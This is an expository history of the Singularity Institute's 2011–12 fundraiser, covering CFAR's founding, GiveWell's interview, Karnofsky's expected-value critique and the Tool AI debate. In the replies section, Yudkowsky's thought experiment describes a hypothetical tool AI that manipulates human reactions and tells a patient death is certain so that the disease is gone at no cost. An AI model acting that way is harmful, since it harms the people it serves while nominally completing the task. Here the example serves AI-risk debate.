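The document on existential risk and optimal philanthropy does not seem to have appeared in 2012. The institute left it out of its July and December lists of achievements. Shulman instead spent dozens of hours getting to know people in the optimal philanthropy movement, and wrote posts on ethical careers for 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. Muehlhauser wrote a series on how to buy reductions in AI risk, with cost estimates for many projects. The series would have helped a donor who already accepted the case for existential risk, but the promised document was meant to make that case. Muehlhauser came closer to doing so in 2013 with the post *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*.

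The December 2011 announcement also listed grant applications among the institute's plans for the coming year. In July 2012, however, Muehlhauser wrote that applying for grants had always been a longer-range goal, and that the institute still needed to be "fixed up" before it was worth trying. Donors could not have known this from the announcement. The institute did advertise for a grants manager that July.

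The credit card was a Capital One card that the institute had introduced in July 2011. According to MIRI, the institute would get $50 after a supporter's first purchase, 2 percent of spending on gas and groceries, and 1 percent of most other spending. At the 1 percent rate, a hundred supporters who each charged $10,000 a year would have brought in only $10,000 annually, and the institute spent $1.3 million in 2012. The institute did not list the card among its results for 2012.

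### The Center for Applied Rationality

The institute's largest project of 2012, handing its rationality training to a new organization, was not on the fundraiser's list. The institute had announced the move in its strategic plan. It wanted to concentrate on AI, and running both under one name confused people. The monthly reports covered the work, but the fundraising appeal's only reference to rationality training was a mention of two camps from 2011.

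Staff called the project "Rationality Org" in December 2011 and "Rationality Group" in January. Salamon led it, with much help from Yudkowsky. They tested lessons on small groups every week, revised them, and published a sample lesson on sunk costs, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The April report, published on 8 May, gave the organization its final name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). A first retreat followed in May, and participants gave an average of 9.4 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they came. That rating reflects their enjoyment more than any improvement in their reasoning, which CFAR was trying to measure with a year-long randomized study of people at its June retreat.

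By July CFAR had tax-exempt status and a website. By December CFAR had run five workshops and was preparing its own fundraiser, and the institute was calling it "now-separate". In 2022 CFAR was still a nonprofit teaching reasoning techniques in Berkeley, according to EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for effective altruists, and Open Philanthropy was among its funders.

Some of the winter money probably helped create CFAR, because Salamon and Yudkowsky, two of the institute's three remaining researchers, were on its payroll while they built the new organization. From July 2012 the institute promised to spend only earmarked gifts on CFAR, but winter donors had not been able to choose whether their money went to it.

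### Muehlhauser's assessment

At the end of July 2012, Muehlhauser reviewed the strategic plan goal by goal in a LessWrong post, *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*. The August newsletter carried his conclusions. He marked all four of the institute's top priorities for 2011 and 2012 with "Check", but thought the institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped. He attributed this largely to the effort that had gone into CFAR, which he considered perhaps the most impressive achievement of the year.

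Muehlhauser was open about what had gone wrong, although he was assessing his own work in a post that ends with a request for donations. The institute had done little to estimate the size of the risk from AI. Yudkowsky was supposed to finish his rationality books even if funding stayed flat, but they were on hold until another author could take them over. One reader called this the only part that "really disappointed me". Muehlhauser had also dropped the goal of five independent board members because he had heard too many "nightmare stories" about large boards.

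The plan has 20 numbered goals. Going by Muehlhauser's comments, the institute had achieved or was on course to achieve 11 of them, had partly achieved five, and had made little progress on four. It did well on seven of the nine goals for attracting people and money, but on only one of the four for solving research problems, and that one was recruitment. Muehlhauser had never expected to achieve one of the other three, solving open problems, by the end of 2012. His supporters were still impatient to see more research, and he said he had been fighting for that change since he became director.

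He was also worried about money. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders, a loss equal to about a third of the winter fundraiser. Reforming the institute took time and sometimes cost a lot, and donors found it unexciting. He wrote that he could see the end of the reforms, but that the institute would not finish them unless its fundraising improved within three to six months.

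### Whose money paid for what?

Nobody can say which of these results the winter donors paid for, because their $143,000 went into the same accounts as the rest of the institute's income. It equalled about 11 percent of the institute's 2012 spending. The summer 2011 donors had also given in response to the same six plans. In July 2012 the institute raised another $300,000, including matching funds, partly for the Summit that the winter donors had already helped to pay for.

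If the fundraiser had failed, the institute would probably still have had the Summit, which roughly paid for itself, the new associates, who were unpaid, and the website, which was already in progress. All three were in Level One of the strategic plan, which required fundraising only to hold steady, but that still took regular fundraisers like this one. With $143,000 less, the institute would have had to draw on its reserves or cut a monthly expense, and its largest was staff. In his list of regrets, Muehlhauser explained why the institute had done so little to estimate the risk from AI, and wrote that he would have liked the cash to hire a researcher.

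## Was the institute a good use of a donor's money?

Most people who argued about the fundraiser agreed that smarter-than-human AI could be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether giving more money to this small organization would make anyone safer. The argument began before the fundraiser and continued in the comments on the LessWrong post that announced it. The fullest version came in May 2012, when GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend the institute.

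### The marginal dollar

The donor who pointed out under Louie Helm's post that the Summit usually broke even concluded that "my marginal dollar will not make or break the Summit". A new website seemed to the donor probably important, but hardly exciting enough to come second on the list of plans. The donor liked the institute and thought the appeal undersold it. In the donor's view, the donation page needed to give readers who had read nothing else a full case that the institute had a great team and a plan likely to work at every step.

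The donor then drafted such a page. The institute replied that it would do the editing if it used the draft, but did not address the point about the Summit. Elsewhere in the thread, Muehlhauser referred a doubtful reader to the appeal's list of plans, which the donor had found weak, and to the strategic plan. The strategic plan was the better answer because it separated what the institute would do anyway from what it would do if fundraising grew by $500,000. Donors still could not learn from it what a smaller sum, such as the drive's $100,000, would add.

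Other readers were unsure about the cause itself. One thought that climate change, asteroids and engineered pathogens might be just as threatening as AI, and that far more people could do something about them. Another wavered between the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute.

### GiveWell's interview

The doubtful reader had been looking at an interview from the previous winter. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reports that GiveWell's followers had been asking about the institute for some time. In February 2011, Karnofsky met Jasen Murray of the visiting fellows program. According to Karnofsky's notes, he asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity, and the answer was "we don't have immediate plans for more funding".

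Murray did mention some possibilities. Vassar wanted to assemble experts to make sense of confusing subjects such as nutrition, though perhaps not as part of the institute. The institute was also considering better living and working space. A project to build Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but the groundwork wasn't ready. The institute had completed the Tallinn–Evans Challenge only weeks before.

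Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten human survival. He doubted that the institute's team could do much about it, and wanted to see patents, publications or products that others had tried and failed to make. He suggested that the institute could develop speech recognition or translation software along the way. The reply was that publishing knowledge useful for building AI might work against the institute's mission. This was consistent, but it gave the institute a reason not to produce the evidence an outsider would find most convincing.

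In the fundraiser thread, Muehlhauser called Murray's answers "problematic" and said they were old and did not represent the institute well. Helm wrote that Karnofsky had picked the one person at the institute who knew nothing about its funding needs, apparently because both men came from New York. He said that calling this an interview with the institute was "a complete lie", and compared it to questioning a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. One reader objected that a person in a tiny organization is more representative than one scout among three million.

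Karnofsky then explained that he had emailed Vassar, the president at the time, to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. A donor and Justin Shovelain, another associate of the institute, were also in the room. Afterwards Murray commented on the notes and asked Karnofsky to show them to Vassar and Amy Willey, who both sent corrections that Karnofsky used. The published notes credit only Murray and Willey, but Helm did not contest the account. He thanked Karnofsky and admitted that he had not known these details.

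Helm was wrong about how the interview came about, but he had some reason to doubt Murray's knowledge, because the notes put annual spending at about $500,000 and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, well below the figures in the institute's 2010 tax return. Muehlhauser's objection was sounder, because the institute had published its plans for expansion six months after the interview. The remark about "no immediate plans" may have been accurate in February but was out of date by December.

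### How far to trust a large estimate

Some supporters thought that such details hardly mattered. They argued that if the institute had any chance of preventing human extinction, the stakes were so high that it must be a better investment than an ordinary charity. Karnofsky compared this to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens an unimaginably large harm unless he is given a few dollars. Anyone who decides by multiplying the size of the harm by its tiny probability will hand over the money. Murray had agreed in the interview that the supporters' reasoning was a bad argument for the institute, but Karnofsky kept hearing it from others.

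He gave his mathematical answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011). Most people, he began, would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted its beer ratings in the same way, by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, then 3.66, to each beer's real ones. By that method, the restaurant with three perfect reviews scores 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews scores 4.70.

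The imaginary reviews act as a prior, a belief held before seeing the new evidence. For charities, Karnofsky proposed combining a prior with an estimate by weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain a figure is. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

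Suppose a donor expects a gift to do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody now estimates that a gift to a particular charity would do 1,000 units, but the estimate is so rough that its standard deviation is also 1,000. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of one millionth:

(1 × 1 + 0.000001 × 1,000) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

The donor should expect about 1.001 units. A claim that the charity is a thousand times better than usual has raised the donor's expectation by a tenth of one percent. A more modest estimate of 10, with a standard deviation of 10, would have raised it to 1.09. (Karnofsky's own example used a prior mean of 0, which makes the pattern even starker: the larger the claim, the closer the answer falls to zero.)

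Much depends on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. Karnofsky defended this assumption for back-of-the-envelope calculations, where the chance that the whole calculation is worthless stays about the same however large the answer is. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow so quickly, but halving the error in this example only raises the result to 1.004.

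Karnofsky advised looking for better evidence instead of larger estimates. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he showed that several independent estimates with the same result deserve more trust than one. In the example above, though, raising the donor's expectation to about 2 would take a thousand such estimates.

Carl Shulman, one of the institute's researchers, thought this showed that something was wrong with the prior. In comments on that post in November 2011, he pointed out that a normal distribution, or bell curve, has such thin tails that a result more than seven standard deviations above average has a chance of one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held such a prior could never believe that smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution had done far more good than typical charity. Even with full hindsight, they would have to conclude that a hoax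 or a mistake was more likely.

Shulman pointed out an even stranger consequence of the prior. Astronomers had spent a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades to track 90 percent of the asteroids large enough to cause an extinction like that of the dinosaurs. If humanity has a vast future, that work was immensely cost-effective, but under the prior no charity can be. The prior would therefore imply that humanity has no vast future, which nobody should be able to conclude by thinking about charities.

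Karnofsky conceded that good done per dollar does not follow a normal distribution. He had chosen one to keep the illustration simple. He thought a log-normal prior, which applies the bell curve to orders of magnitude, was defensible and led to the same broad conclusions. He had not proved that those conclusions held for other distributions, and he asked critics to propose a specific alternative.

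Switching to orders of magnitude makes more difference than he suggested. If a prior centered on 1 and an estimate of 1,000 could each easily be wrong by a factor of 10, they get equal weight, and the middle of the adjusted range is about 32. If the estimate could instead be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the middle drops to about 2. Nobody could say how uncertain an estimate of the institute's value was, but a factor of 1,000 does not seem excessive.

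Helm misstated the argument in the fundraiser thread. He attributed to Shulman the claim that GiveWell, if it had existed a century earlier, would have opposed paying for smallpox eradication. Shulman replied that he had said the example priors would have ruled out such successes. He had meant this as a sign that the priors were too narrow even for Karnofsky, who could obviously be persuaded by enough evidence. Separately, Shulman did think that Karnofsky gave too little weight to the chance of a very large human future.

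Karnofsky told Helm that his own argument was closer to "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" than to dismissing such claims outright. He did disagree with Shulman about what a reasonable prior looks like. Shulman wanted one with fatter tails, because a universe that allows enormous payoffs is not much more complicated to describe than one that doesn't. Karnofsky replied that neither of them had specified a prior precisely enough to settle the matter.

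Fatter tails alone would not have made the institute a good choice. Shulman noted that they raise the value of anything that slightly improves humanity's chances, possibly including vaccines for African children, and that projects aimed at extinction risks have to compete with one another. Donors would still have needed to know whether the institute's work was any good.

Muehlhauser accepted that such adjustments are generally needed and wrote his own article about them, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Both men were working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by the time Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discussed their solutions together.

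### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong on 11 May, less than three months after the fundraiser ended. GiveWell had previously considered the institute outside its scope. Its new program, GiveWell Labs, could look at any kind of charity, but it still did not plan to recommend this one. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky had given his own opinions about AI little weight. After long discussions with the institute's supporters and others, he now thought that his objections were important and that the institute had not answered them.

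He first imagined that the institute had designed what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 percent if the institute then switched it on. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes, and this plan would get only one attempt.

Karnofsky also thought the institute was neglecting a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it, whereas an "agent" would work out the best action and carry it out. He believed programmers could build even a very intelligent AI as a tool and use it to study how to make agents safe, which might make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

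His remaining objection was that the institute expected a sudden jump to general AI, but ordinary software might gradually change the world beyond recognition first. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant. In GiveWell (2011), a published exchange with Jaan Tallinn, he had already compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. If he was right, the institute's central research was worth little, however well the institute was run.

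He did not think the institute was well managed either. He wrote that its goals were too vague to measure and that it preferred people who already agreed with it to critics. He had seen no statement from Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing its specific views, and he wasn't convinced that its staff were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't prove that the writer can play. However, he had a good impression of the new leadership, including Helm, who had attacked his interview a few months earlier.

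Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which they could recommend grants later. He thought withholding money would serve the institute's mission better than donating, because it would give the institute a reason to improve. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorized replies.

### The replies

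Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argued that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only when stated in English. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will cure cancer. Nobody can check the prediction, so people have to trust it. If the designers tell the tool to choose plans that people will understand or like, it has to predict how they will react to its answers, and those reactions become part of what it is optimizing. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that death is certain and close. The patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

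He concluded that a tool would need much the same safety experts as an agent. He also denied that tools were the obvious approach, since leading AI researchers had proposed many other solutions and a great deal of software already acts without human approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix. A systems administrator commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that when a program answered a question reliably, he usually let it act by itself to save himself the trouble.

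Karnofsky responded with a procedure based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute a plan and print it. People would question the program about the plan's consequences and adjust it until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can pursue only goals about its own sensory input. Nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, so the procedure failed at its first step. This was a good argument that the problem needed specialists, but much weaker evidence that the institute employed the right ones.

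Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique, and he told Karnofsky that the complaints in it were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. He agreed with many of the complaints about the organization. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisors, most said that nobody there had asked for their advice before. He also admitted that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. MIRI later cited several favorable evaluations in an appeal, although one of the evaluators, Daniel Dewey, had been a research associate there.

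Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about what donations had done for the institute. Yudkowsky wrote that the recent improvements would have been impossible without increased funding. Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little, less than some things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky then explained what he had meant. He and others had failed to run the organization well, he said, and donations had kept it going long enough to take a chance on paying Muehlhauser, who became its new director, to stay.

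In July 2012 Muehlhauser answered the advice to withhold money. He said that a charity that holds a donor-advised fund has no obligation to follow the donor's wishes, and that a new organization would need years to gather the staff, supporters and experience the institute already had. He thought reforming the institute was easier than replacing it. He also denied relying on tiny probabilities, because he thought the chance of a large impact was substantial.

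Karnofsky appreciated the replies but did not change his recommendation. He thought Muehlhauser was comparing the institute mainly with the very few other groups that worked on AI risk. Karnofsky compared the institute with every organization that asked for donations, because a donor could give to any charity.
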